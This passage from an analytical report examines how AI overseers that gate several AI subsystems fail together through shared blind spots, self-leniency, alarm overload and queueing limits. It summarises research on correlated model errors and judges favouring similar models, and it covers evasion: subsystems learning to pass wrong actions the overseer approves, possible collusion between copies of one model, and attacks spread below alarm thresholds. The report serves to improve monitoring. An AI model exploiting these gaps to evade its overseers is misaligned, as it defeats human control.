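Voting protected the system from its weakest model but was not clearly better than using the best model alone. If the voter failed 5% of the time, the calculated range would rise to 8.3–10.8%, which is hardly better than using the middle model alone.

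Raising γ from 0 to 100% increased the upper limit only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The small increase isn't reassuring, because the shared part can't exceed the failure rate of the strongest model, which hardly ever failed. The calculation doesn't account for failures that only the two weaker models share, even though two models are enough to win the vote.

The observed failures can't show how large that blind spot is. If the two weaker models failed independently, they should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, all of Gemini's failures came from one chemical and Qwen's from three, so the lack of overlap could easily be chance. The vote failed once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer and the remaining two models had to agree. Tunctürk and colleagues had left this fallback out of their calculation, and they recommend testing the combination rule as carefully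 as any model. They present the figures as a demonstration of the method, and data from nine chemicals can't support a stronger claim.

### One overseer as a common cause

All four of the shop's subsystems depend on the same overseer, so a defect in it can expose all of them, even if they run on separate processors and come from four different companies. If the overseer wrongly treated a deletion as approved by the manager, a mistake Claude Code's classifier sometimes made about its users' approval, it might let the planner schedule the deletion, the code writer prepare it, the database agent run it and the message sender announce it.

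To compare this with separate overseers, suppose any overseer has a 5% chance of containing such a defect. The last column assumes that the four overseers' defects are independent.

| | One shared overseer | Four different overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one subsystem is exposed | 5% | 18.5% |
| Chance that all four are exposed | 5% | 0.0006% |
| Average number of subsystems exposed | 0.2 | 0.2 |

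The average is the same, but a shared overseer's failure exposes all the subsystems at once. Four overseers are better for a shop that can tolerate a fault in one subsystem at a time. If a single exposed subsystem could ruin the business, one overseer is better, and engineers have only one to test and repair. Four copies of the same model would share the defect, so they would have no advantage over one. Even four different models would probably share some defects, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave.

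Repeated checks by one overseer can also fail together. The shop's overseer could check the planner's instruction, then the query, then the deletion. With a 10% miss rate at each stage, independent checks would let only one error in 1,000 through. But if the overseer misses an error because it misunderstands the manager's request, it will probably make the same mistake at all three stages, and the combined miss rate could stay close to 10%.

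### Testing for joint failures

The most direct test uses cases with known answers and counts how often both systems fail. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, do this for pairs of programs written by language models, and their calculation also works for an overseer and a subsystem. If one fails on *F*₁ of *T* cases and the other on *F*₂, independence predicts that both will fail on:

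expected overlap = *F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T*

If a subsystem makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases and the overseer makes 500, the expected number of cases where both fail by chance is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. If both failed on 71 cases, that would be 20 standard deviations above the expected number, so chance could not plausibly explain it.

Nogueira and colleagues analyse ordinary and edge cases separately, because the calculation treats every case as equally hard. This helps to find the cause of an overlap, but the shop should also look at the combined figure, because the wrong accounts still disappear even if hard cases explain the whole overlap. The models in the Nogueira study, like the agents in the repeat of the 1986 experiment, failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

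#### Planting errors

A good subsystem makes few errors, so collecting 200 of them could take a long time. Engineers can instead plant errors by taking correct outputs, altering them and sending them to the overseer. If the overseer has a miss rate *m*, it catches all of *n* independent planted errors with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* that makes this probability 5%:

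*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the overseer misses none of *n* errors, the bound is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 errors. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 errors without a miss. If the overseer missed three of the 300, the bound would rise to about 2.6%.

The calculation assumes that the 300 errors are independent trials. If they all come from one reversed query repeated with different dates, they may count as little more than one trial. Tunctürk and colleagues had this problem with their repeated submissions and estimated their effective sample size at between 9 and 267.

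The bound also holds only for errors like the planted ones. Suppose 90% of the code writer's real errors resemble those in the test, and the overseer misses 1% of them. The other 10% come from a blind spot the two systems share, and the overseer misses 80% of those. Its overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80%, or 8.9%, nearly nine times the bound from the test.

The test is likely to miss blind spots because somebody has to think of the errors. Knight and Leveson pointed out that people who write test data may well make the same mistakes as the programmers. They cited a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. If the shop asked a language model similar to both the code writer and the overseer to invent the errors, all three might overlook the same kinds.

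A better collection would include real errors found without the overseer's help, for example through customer complaints or comparisons with backups. The shop could also have people check a random sample of the actions the overseer allowed. With the failure rates from the first table and a correlation of 0.2, a sample of 300 would contain about two wrong actions, so a useful audit would need several thousand. The audit would be slow, but it could reveal a blind spot that nobody had guessed in advance, provided the people checking don't share it.

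Repairs can also make joint failures a larger share of the failures that remain. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging an N-version system makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If the shop's engineers used the same list of errors to improve both the code writer and the overseer, they would remove those errors from both and leave both untested on everything else. Separate lists would reduce this risk, much as Knight and Leveson's separate acceptance tests did. The engineers should also keep a third set that they never use for repairs, so that they can measure the overlap again afterwards.

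## Evidence that language models share blind spots, and what reduces them

Nobody appears to have published a value of *r*, the correlation between two systems' failures, for a working overseer and the subsystems it monitors. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which many language models answer the same questions or grade one another's answers.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

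*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It uses the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford.

On HELM, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among each question's three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

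Suppose the shop's overseer works out its own answer and flags the subsystem's answer if the two differ. It then misses an error only if it also gets the case wrong and makes the same mistake:

miss rate = share of the subsystem's errors that the overseer also gets wrong × share of those on which their answers match

If the overseer also got half of the subsystem's wrong cases wrong, and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of that half, it would miss 30% of the subsystem's errors. In another 20%, it would reach a different wrong answer and block the action, which would still save the accounts. A database query can go wrong in far more than three ways, so chance matches would be rarer. But some mistakes, such as reversing a date comparison, are easy for anyone writing queries to make.

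The multiple-choice format may explain some of the agreement, because a tempting wrong option attracts many models at once. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that a preference for certain answer letters was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after overall skill. That pattern depended on one small model, so it justifies caution about the format but hardly explains results from 349 models.

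Kim and colleagues also used a regression to estimate which characteristics of two models are associated with higher agreement between them. The last row of the table is the sum of three terms from that regression.

| Change in agreement when both models are wrong | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
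| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Buying the overseer from another company might therefore lower the agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points, and choosing a more accurate model could cancel that reduction. Models from different companies can also be unexpectedly similar. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

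### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

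To find the observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products for each question, and average the totals over all questions. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each question has *k* options, then:

expected agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1)

For two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If they agreed 76% of the time, CAPA would be 0.31. A value of zero means they agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would.

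Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity between models affects judgement by giving 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard questions in 14 subjects. Each model answered each question once as multiple choice and once in its own words. Nine judge models then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble good judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

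A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will mark the wrong answer as right, even if it doesn't recognise the model as related to it. Kim and colleagues reproduced this effect by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. An overseer weaker than its subsystem could therefore raise many false alarms in cases where the subsystem is right and the overseer is wrong.

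### Whether more capable models are more alike

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA values. Goel and colleagues worry about this because people will rely more on AI oversight as mistakes become harder for humans to detect, just when the overseer and the subsystem would be most alike. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure.

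Better models have already solved the easy questions, so their errors may be similar simply because they cluster on the hard ones. Goel and colleagues checked this and found that similarity was only slightly higher for harder questions.

Faulty answer keys are another possible explanation. If 3% of the keys are wrong and every model answers those questions correctly, they would make up 6% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 50%, but 30% for a model that scores 90%. Better models would then seem to share more of their errors, even though their answers to these questions were right. This could matter on HELM's easier questions, but it probably explains less of the result on MMLU-Pro, where even the large Llama model scored only about 50%.

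The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that similar fine-tuning contributes to it. A preliminary analysis also suggested that changing the network's architecture may not be enough to make models differ.

### Forecasts of real events

Models can also share errors on forecasting questions, which have no tempting wrong options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with outcomes known by the end of 2025. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

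Spiro concludes that the models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". But this definition of error would produce high correlations even for faultless forecasters. Suppose two people know that a coin is fair and both forecast a 50% chance of heads. Their errors are −0.5 whenever it lands heads and +0.5 whenever it lands tails, so they correlate perfectly although neither person has made a mistake. In general:

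error = (forecast − best possible forecast) + (best possible forecast − outcome)

The second part is the unpredictability of the event, which is the same for every forecaster. Spiro doesn't separate the two parts, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. The models' errors had an average variance of about 0.162 and an average covariance of about 0.125. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had a mean squared error of 0.084. If that figure measured the unpredictability exactly, it would account for two thirds of the covariance, and the correlation between the models' own mistakes would be about 0.5.

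The true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.5. Metaculus users also make mistakes, so the events may have been more predictable than their score suggests, which would make the correlation higher. But the users could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models received only its title and a description, so the unpredictable part may have been larger for the models. If it was 0.12, the correlation between the models' own mistakes would be only about 0.1.

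All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared blind spot than the correlation. The correlation doesn't reflect this because calculating it involves subtracting each model's average error.

Predicting the same outcome correlates forecasters' errors more when surprises in that outcome are large compared with the forecasters' own mistakes. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), models that forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States fell into a few families. Errors often correlated above 0.95 within a family but only weakly or negatively between families, although every model was predicting the same case counts.

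### Tests on models from 2026

The studies by Goel, Kim and Spiro used models that are now at least a year old. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, to see whether the way two models write predicts whether they will make the same mistakes.

They measured the difference in writing with a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two replies have patterns in common, compressing them together saves extra space. With C(*x*) as the compressed length of reply *x*, and *xy* as the two replies joined:

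distance = (C(*xy*) − smaller of C(*x*) and C(*y*)) / larger of C(*x*) and C(*y*)

Tieman and Markou applied this to about 190,000 replies to open-ended requests. They then removed the part of the distance due to how often each character appears, leaving the part that depends on the order of the text.

The models also answered questions from ten unrelated benchmarks, five times each. For every pair of models, Tieman and Markou calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected the result for the pair's error rates and for how often the other models chose each wrong answer. A score of zero means the pair agreed no more often than expected by chance.

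The pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167, and those with the least similar scored 0.086. Relative to chance, shared errors were about half as common in the least similar pairs, but they did not disappear. Similarity in the meaning of the replies made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes.

The link with writing style was fairly weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22. It held on all ten benchmarks after Tieman and Markou accounted for capability and meaning, but was statistically significant on only four. They didn't test whether a system built from dissimilar models makes fewer mistakes. Their scores are on a different scale from *r*, so the shop cannot use them in the joint-failure formula.

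*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a much higher figure, an average correlation of 0.90 between the deviations of one group of frontier models on 62 tasks. This figure doesn't account for tasks that are hard for every model, so it has the same weakness as Spiro's. The 2026 results support the view that models share errors, but they don't show whether similarity still rises with capability among the newest models.

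### Where shared errors come from

#### Training text and base models

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and some of their errors may come from the people who wrote it. Spiro compared the models' average bias in five subject areas with that of Metaculus users before ChatGPT appeared, and found a correlation of 0.87. Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, and the correlation was −0.28 for questions resolved after ChatGPT's launch. But if models do inherit human errors, people who check the shop's overseer will share some of its blind spots.

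Two systems built on the same base model share more than their training text. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a model instructed to be obsessed with cats generated only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that this happens when the two models share a base model.

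If the shop fine-tuned its overseer on the code writer's output, a similar process might pass on habits that inspecting the training data would not reveal. This is speculative, because a fondness for cats is very different from a tendency to reverse date comparisons. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

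#### Leniency towards one's own work

A model's leniency about its own work is different from a false belief it shares with other models. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, isolated this leniency by having models rate the same action in different settings. In one test, a model wrote a fix for a real software problem and then rated it, either in the same conversation or in a new one that presented the fix as a user's text.

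When the model rated fixes in a new conversation, it scored a working fix above a faulty one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the rating came as a follow-up question, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. The ratings rose mainly for the faulty fixes. In another test, the conversation format made a monitor five times as likely to approve code with a security flaw. The bias appeared in all ten models studied, though not in every task, and letting one of the models reason more did not consistently reduce it.

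The effect was strongest when a model rated something it had just written. A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' work could therefore miss the problem. Khullar and colleagues warn that their tasks were simpler than long sessions with real agents.

Some researchers have suggested that a capable model might deliberately spare a copy of itself. Khullar and colleagues didn't test this, but their results show that an overseer can be lenient without any such plan. If an engineer found the shop's overseer approving mistakes by a system that runs the same model, they could not conclude from this that the two were cooperating.

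#### Training a subsystem on the overseer's verdicts

A company might use the overseer's verdicts as training data, so that the subsystem learns to avoid whatever the overseer blocks. Suppose the code writer makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, the overseer misses 10% of them, and the training removes 90% of the errors that the overseer catches.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the overseer catches | 180 | 18 |
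| Errors the overseer misses | 20 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 53% |

The code writer has improved, and far fewer of its queries need a second attempt. But just as many wrong queries reach the database as before, and the overseer now misses more than half of the remaining errors. The shop would see in its records only that alarms had fallen by 90%. The result could be worse than in the table, because the training rewards any wrong query the overseer approves and so might make such queries more common.

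The nearest experimental evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the larger model's average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller model's 79.2%. The gains were greater on tasks where the two models were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy.

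Goel and colleagues also looked at the questions that the smaller model got wrong but the larger model could answer after training on correct labels. When the larger model trained on the smaller model's labels instead, it still answered 71.9% of these questions correctly. It failed on the other 28% or so, which means a student can end up with a substantial share of its teacher's blind spots, though not all of them.

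This experiment used labels rather than an overseer's verdicts, and the students could not earn a reward by finding answers that the teacher wrongly approved. The shop could reduce the danger by using one overseer for training and a dissimilar one at the gate, but it would have to pay for both, and any blind spot they shared would remain.

### Showing a model its error as someone else's

The research on leniency suggests that even a copy of the code writer might be useful as an overseer if it worked in a separate conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this idea on 14 models that don't produce long reasoning before they answer. Tsui planted the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and measured how often the model went on to reach the correct answer:

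blind spot = 1 − (share corrected as its own / share corrected as the user's)

The average blind spot was 64.5%, so a model that corrected 80% of the errors in users' messages would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own replies. The models had the knowledge to correct many more of their own errors than they did.

Tsui attributes this largely to training examples that rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, most of which contained corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, so the problem may be much smaller in many current models. This is compatible with Khullar's finding that more reasoning failed to remove the leniency, because correcting an answer is a different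 task from rating it.

The planted errors may overstate how many mistakes a model would catch on a second look. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models probably lacked the knowledge to correct many of the others. An overseer only needs to notice that something is wrong, so it might catch a larger share. But a copy of the model that wrote the code would probably still miss most of the mistakes that come from a misunderstanding.

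### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

#### A separate context and hidden authorship

The shop's overseer already runs on its own machine and reads each proposal in a separate context, which avoids most of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured. However, it must process the whole record again. Continuing the subsystem's conversation would save that computing power but bring the leniency back.

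Hiding which model wrote a piece of work takes almost no effort but probably achieves little. When Khullar and colleagues told models in a fresh context that they or another model had written some code, the average ratings typically changed by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Removing the names also would not correct a false belief that both models hold.

#### A dissimilar model

Another developer's model is the obvious choice, but which company made a model had only a small effect in Kim's data. This suggests that the shop should measure how much difference another developer's model would make before paying for it. The joint-failure test from the previous section would measure this directly, but it needs cases with known answers. Tieman and Markou's compression method needs only written replies, so it could help the shop draw up a shortlist.

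Training models on different data should in principle reduce shared blind spots, though there is little direct evidence. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest general models made very similar forecasts, while a model fine-tuned for forecasting differed from them more. Tsui's experiment shows that a small amount of new training data can greatly reduce one weakness. But the shop would have to know about a weakness to choose data that reduces it. Making a model less similar to others without harming its abilities is also an open problem, according to Goel and colleagues.

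#### Fixed rules

A rule-based check isn't trained on the text that misled the models. Before a deletion, a short program could look up the last login of every selected account and block the deletion if any login was within the past three years. This would catch a reversed date comparison even if the query looked plausible to a language model.

The program would miss any case its author had not thought of, such as an account that should stay open for legal reasons. Engineers would have to write and maintain a separate rule for each kind of action, and they could write the same misconception into a rule that the models had learned from their training. None of the experiments in this section compared rules with language models as overseers, so the program's advantage is inferred from the logic of the check rather than measured.

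#### Several overseers

More overseers add less protection than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models on about 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges with an average correlation *r*, the number of independent votes that would be equally useful is:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

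The nine judges on this panel are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and no method of combining their votes could have produced the right answer on those.

Choosing judges that differ matters more than adding judges. Within the panel, the correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The table applies these values to two overseers, each with the 10% miss rate and 2% false alarm rate from the report's first example. The gate blocks an action if either overseer flags it. The calculation assumes the same correlation for misses and false alarms, which nobody has tested for overseers like these.

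| | Misses in 100 wrong actions | False alarms in 9,900 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 10 | 198 |
| Two, correlation 0.60 | 6.4 | 276 |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 4.5 | 316 |
| Two, correlation 0.16 | 2.4 | 361 |
| Two, independent | 1 | 392 |

Adding a second overseer with an average correlation to the first would roughly halve the misses, but it would also double the computation and stop about 120 more harmless actions. The least similar pair would catch more errors but raise more false alarms, because the two would seldom flag the same harmless action.

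Overseers could also discuss a case before they vote. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. Giving each member different evidence also prevented the group from simply converging on one view. In the shop, one overseer could read the query while another looked at a sample of the accounts the query selected.

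#### A weaker overseer for the sake of difference

The most accurate models tend to be the most alike, so the shop may have to give up some accuracy to get an overseer that differs from the systems it checks. That trade-off can be worthwhile in a group of forecasters. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace in the best combination because its forecasts differed most from the others'.

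A single overseer at a gate has no other votes to correct its mistakes, so lower accuracy does more direct harm. The joint-failure formula gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy the shop could lose without being worse off. Suppose the code writer fails in 2% of cases, and a different overseer would reduce the correlation between the writer's failures and the overseer's from 0.2 to 0.1.

| | Overseer's overall error rate | Correlation *r* | Wrong actions allowed in 10,000 cases | False alarms in 10,000 cases |
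|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but similar | 5% | 0.2 | 71 | 429 |
| Weaker and different | 8% | 0.1 | 54 | 746 |
| Much weaker and different | 12% | 0.1 | 70 | 1,130 |

The overseer with an 8% error rate lets fewer wrong actions through than the stronger one but raises about 74% more false alarms. At a 12% error rate, almost all the extra protection is gone and the false alarms have more than doubled. The weaker overseer might be acceptable to the shop for deletions, which are rare and hard to reverse, but would be a poor choice for checking every message to a customer.

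## How many subsystems one overseer can watch

An overseer's span is the number of subsystems it watches. With each subsystem added to the shop's four, the overseer has more actions to judge and raises more false alarms, even if its error rates stay the same.

### The alarm arithmetic

Suppose each of the four subsystems takes 10,000 actions a day, and 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. The overseer misses 5% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it catches 3.8 of the 4 harmful actions and raises about 400 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. The table extends the example to more subsystems and assumes that a person needs two minutes to check an alarm.

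| Subsystems | Actions a day | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Hours to check all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40,000 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 400 | 13 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 19 | 1 | 2,000 | 67 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 336 |

The share of alarms that are real is the same in every row. If *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

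share of alarms that are real = *b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This formula doesn't include the span, but a larger span increases the number of alarms, which matters most if people have to read them. If the gate just sends a flagged action back for another attempt, as Claude Code does, 400 retries among 40,000 actions may be tolerable.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500, which is roughly the rate of harm itself. A benchmark can hide this problem because if half of its test cases were harmful, 99% of the same overseer's alarms would be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more harmful cases than real use does. It therefore gives little weight to F1, a common score that combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are real.

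The paper recommends starting from the number of alarms people can review. If the shop's staff can check 100 a day and each subsystem takes about 10,000 harmless actions a day, the false alarm rate can be at most about 1% divided by the number of subsystems, or 0.25% for four and 0.05% for 20. Some overseers cannot reach such a low rate at any threshold. If an overseer scores actions from 0 to 10 and gives 0.1% of harmless actions a 10, then even flagging only the 10s produces 10 false alarms a day per subsystem. With ten subsystems, that is 100 false alarms a day, as many as the staff can check.

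An overall false alarm budget can also hide large differences between subsystems. A false alarm rate of 1% across the shop could mean 3% for the database agent and about 0.3% for each of the others. Gao suggests limiting the rate for the worst group or giving each group its own budget, but had too few cases in several groups to test this. A 5% limit requires at least 59 harmless tasks per threshold, as calculated earlier, so 20 subsystems with separate thresholds would need at least 1,180.

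Another approach is to compare the harm prevented with the time lost to false alarms. In the shop, the overseer raises about 105 false alarms for every harmful action it catches. If each false alarm takes two minutes, that is worthwhile when the action would have deleted the customer database, but not when the harm is a badly worded email.

### The queue at the gate

A gate also has to keep up with the subsystems from one second to the next. Suppose the overseer takes 0.1 seconds on average to reach a verdict, so it can clear 10 actions a second, and each subsystem proposes 2 a second when busy. (This overseer is much faster than the one in the refund example, which took 5 seconds.)

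The simplest queueing model assumes that actions arrive at random moments, independently of one another. The time per verdict also varies at random, following an exponential distribution, and a single overseer takes the actions in order. If the arrival rate is below the clearing rate, the average time from proposal to verdict is:

mean delay = 1 / (clearing rate − arrival rate)

| Busy subsystems | Actions a second | Mean delay |
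|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.125 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 0.17 seconds |
| 3 | 6 | 0.25 seconds |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 seconds |
| 5 | 10 | Grows without limit |

With four subsystems, one action in 20 takes longer than about 1.5 seconds. With five, the overseer can clear exactly as many actions as arrive on average, but this isn't enough because every burst adds to the backlog and the overseer can never make up the time it loses when the queue is empty. With six, the backlog would grow by about 2 actions a second, or 7,200 an hour.

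An overseer's daily capacity can overstate how many subsystems it can watch at once. An overseer that judges 10 actions a second could judge 864,000 in a day, enough for 86 subsystems with 10,000 actions each. But a subsystem working at 2 actions a second finishes its 10,000 in 83 minutes, and if all the subsystems run during the same 83 minutes, the overseer can serve only four. The shop might therefore gain more from moving some of the work to the night than from buying a faster overseer.

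The model underestimates the queue when actions arrive in bursts, as they may when a planner hands out several jobs at once. It overestimates the queue if each subsystem waits for a verdict before proposing another action. Five subsystems can then have at most five actions in the queue, so overload slows their work instead of creating an endless backlog. Delegation also makes the arrival rate harder to predict. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that when agents delegate to other agents, activity speeds up and people have less time to intervene.

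### Sampling, first checks and extra copies

Suppose the shop expands to ten subsystems that are all busy at once, proposing 20 actions a second. The table compares three remedies under the same queueing model. The first check is a hypothetical filter that takes negligible time and sends 20% of harmless actions and 98% of harmful ones to the overseer.

| | Mean delay for reviewed actions | Overall miss rate | False alarms an hour |
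|---|---|---|---|
| Review a random 40% | 0.5 seconds | 62% | 288 |
| Cheap first check | 0.17 seconds | 6.9% | 144 to 720 |
| Three copies of the overseer sharing one queue | 0.14 seconds | 5% | 720 |

Random sampling is a poor gate because it lets 60% of harmful actions through unread. It works much better for estimating error rates afterwards. The shop could reduce the danger by reviewing every deletion and sampling only searches, but sorting actions this way is already a simple first check.

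Sampling also breaks up sequences of events. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of 45 agents that produce 100,000 log lines a minute, of which the operator keeps 10%. If five related events occurred in five different agents, a random 10% sample would contain two or more of them only about 8% of the time, so most investigations would begin with one event or none.

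Filtering actions with a quick first check preserves most of the overseer's accuracy if the filter is good. With the 20% filter, the overseer could serve 20 busy subsystems at the same half-second delay it now has with four. The number of false alarms depends on whether the filter removes the harmless actions that the overseer would have flagged by mistake. If the filter and the overseer flag the same actions, the filter saves computation without reducing false alarms. A filter that examines one action at a time can also discard part of a pattern that is visible only across subsystems.

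Extra copies keep the miss rate at 5% but use three times as much computing power and don't reduce false alarms. Two copies with four subsystems each would have a mean delay of 0.5 seconds, but sharing a queue would cut that to about 0.28 seconds. The copies have the same blind spots as the original, and if each sees only the actions it judges, none of them sees everything happening in the shop.

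### Harm spread over several subsystems

The main argument for a central view is that harm spread over several subsystems can look harmless in each, as with the customer list that one subsystem exported and another emailed. An overseer can detect that case from just two actions, but it can detect others only from aggregate figures.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which 100 attempts to break safety rules reach a group of 45 agents within five minutes. Each agent receives about two, which at the example's traffic rate is about 1% of its requests, below the 3% that would trigger its alarm. The scenario comes from a list of threats that the researchers generated with AI and an expert reviewed, so it doesn't measure how often such attacks happen.

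Adding up the requests would not be enough to detect the attack, because the attempts also make up about 1.1% of the whole group's requests, so a central alarm set at 3% would not go off either. The central overseer needs to compare the number of rule violations with the number that normally occurs. Suppose violations normally make up 0.5% of requests. An agent that handles 200 requests in five minutes would average one violation, and two or more would occur about a quarter of the time. The whole group would average 45, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 100 would be far outside the normal range. A central overseer could also notice that many of the attempts came from the same accounts.

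This kind of problem can arise without an attacker. In another invented example from Nguyen and colleagues, 45 customer service agents work in general, technical and billing teams, and each team receives complaints about refunds. One team retrains an agent to recognise refund requests, and another changes when it passes them on. Only the combined records show that the system sends 40% of refund requests to the wrong team first, so customers have to explain their problem repeatedly.

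The shop's engineers might miss something similar if they tested each subsystem separately. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented testing practices, point out that components can each produce valid outputs that conflict when combined. This supports testing the assembled system, but it doesn't show that one overseer would find the conflicts.

The overseer has to know the order of events to compare them across subsystems. Nguyen and colleagues describe two machines, one with a clock 3 seconds fast and the other with a clock 2 seconds slow, so simultaneous events on the two machines appear 5 seconds apart. The shop can avoid this by having the gate timestamp every message using a single clock.

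Memory is a harder problem. Suppose the overseer's context window holds a million tokens, and each action and its surrounding record take up 500. It can then hold 2,000 actions. With four busy subsystems this covers about four minutes, but with 45 it covers only 22 seconds, far less than the length of the five-minute attack. The overseer could keep running totals or summaries instead, but these might lose the details that connect two events.

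### The agent-scaling study

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), is the largest controlled comparison of ways to organise several agents. (This is Yubin Kim, not the Kim who studied correlated errors.) The researchers tested 260 configurations, combining up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five architectures on six benchmarks. They used the same prompts and tools for every architecture and matched the computing budgets.

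In the single-agent architecture, one model did the whole task. The independent architecture used three agents that worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised architecture, an orchestrator assigned work to three sub-agents and checked their results before combining them. The decentralised architecture had three agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid architecture was the centralised one with some direct communication between sub-agents.

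| | Average success rate | Extra reasoning turns | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
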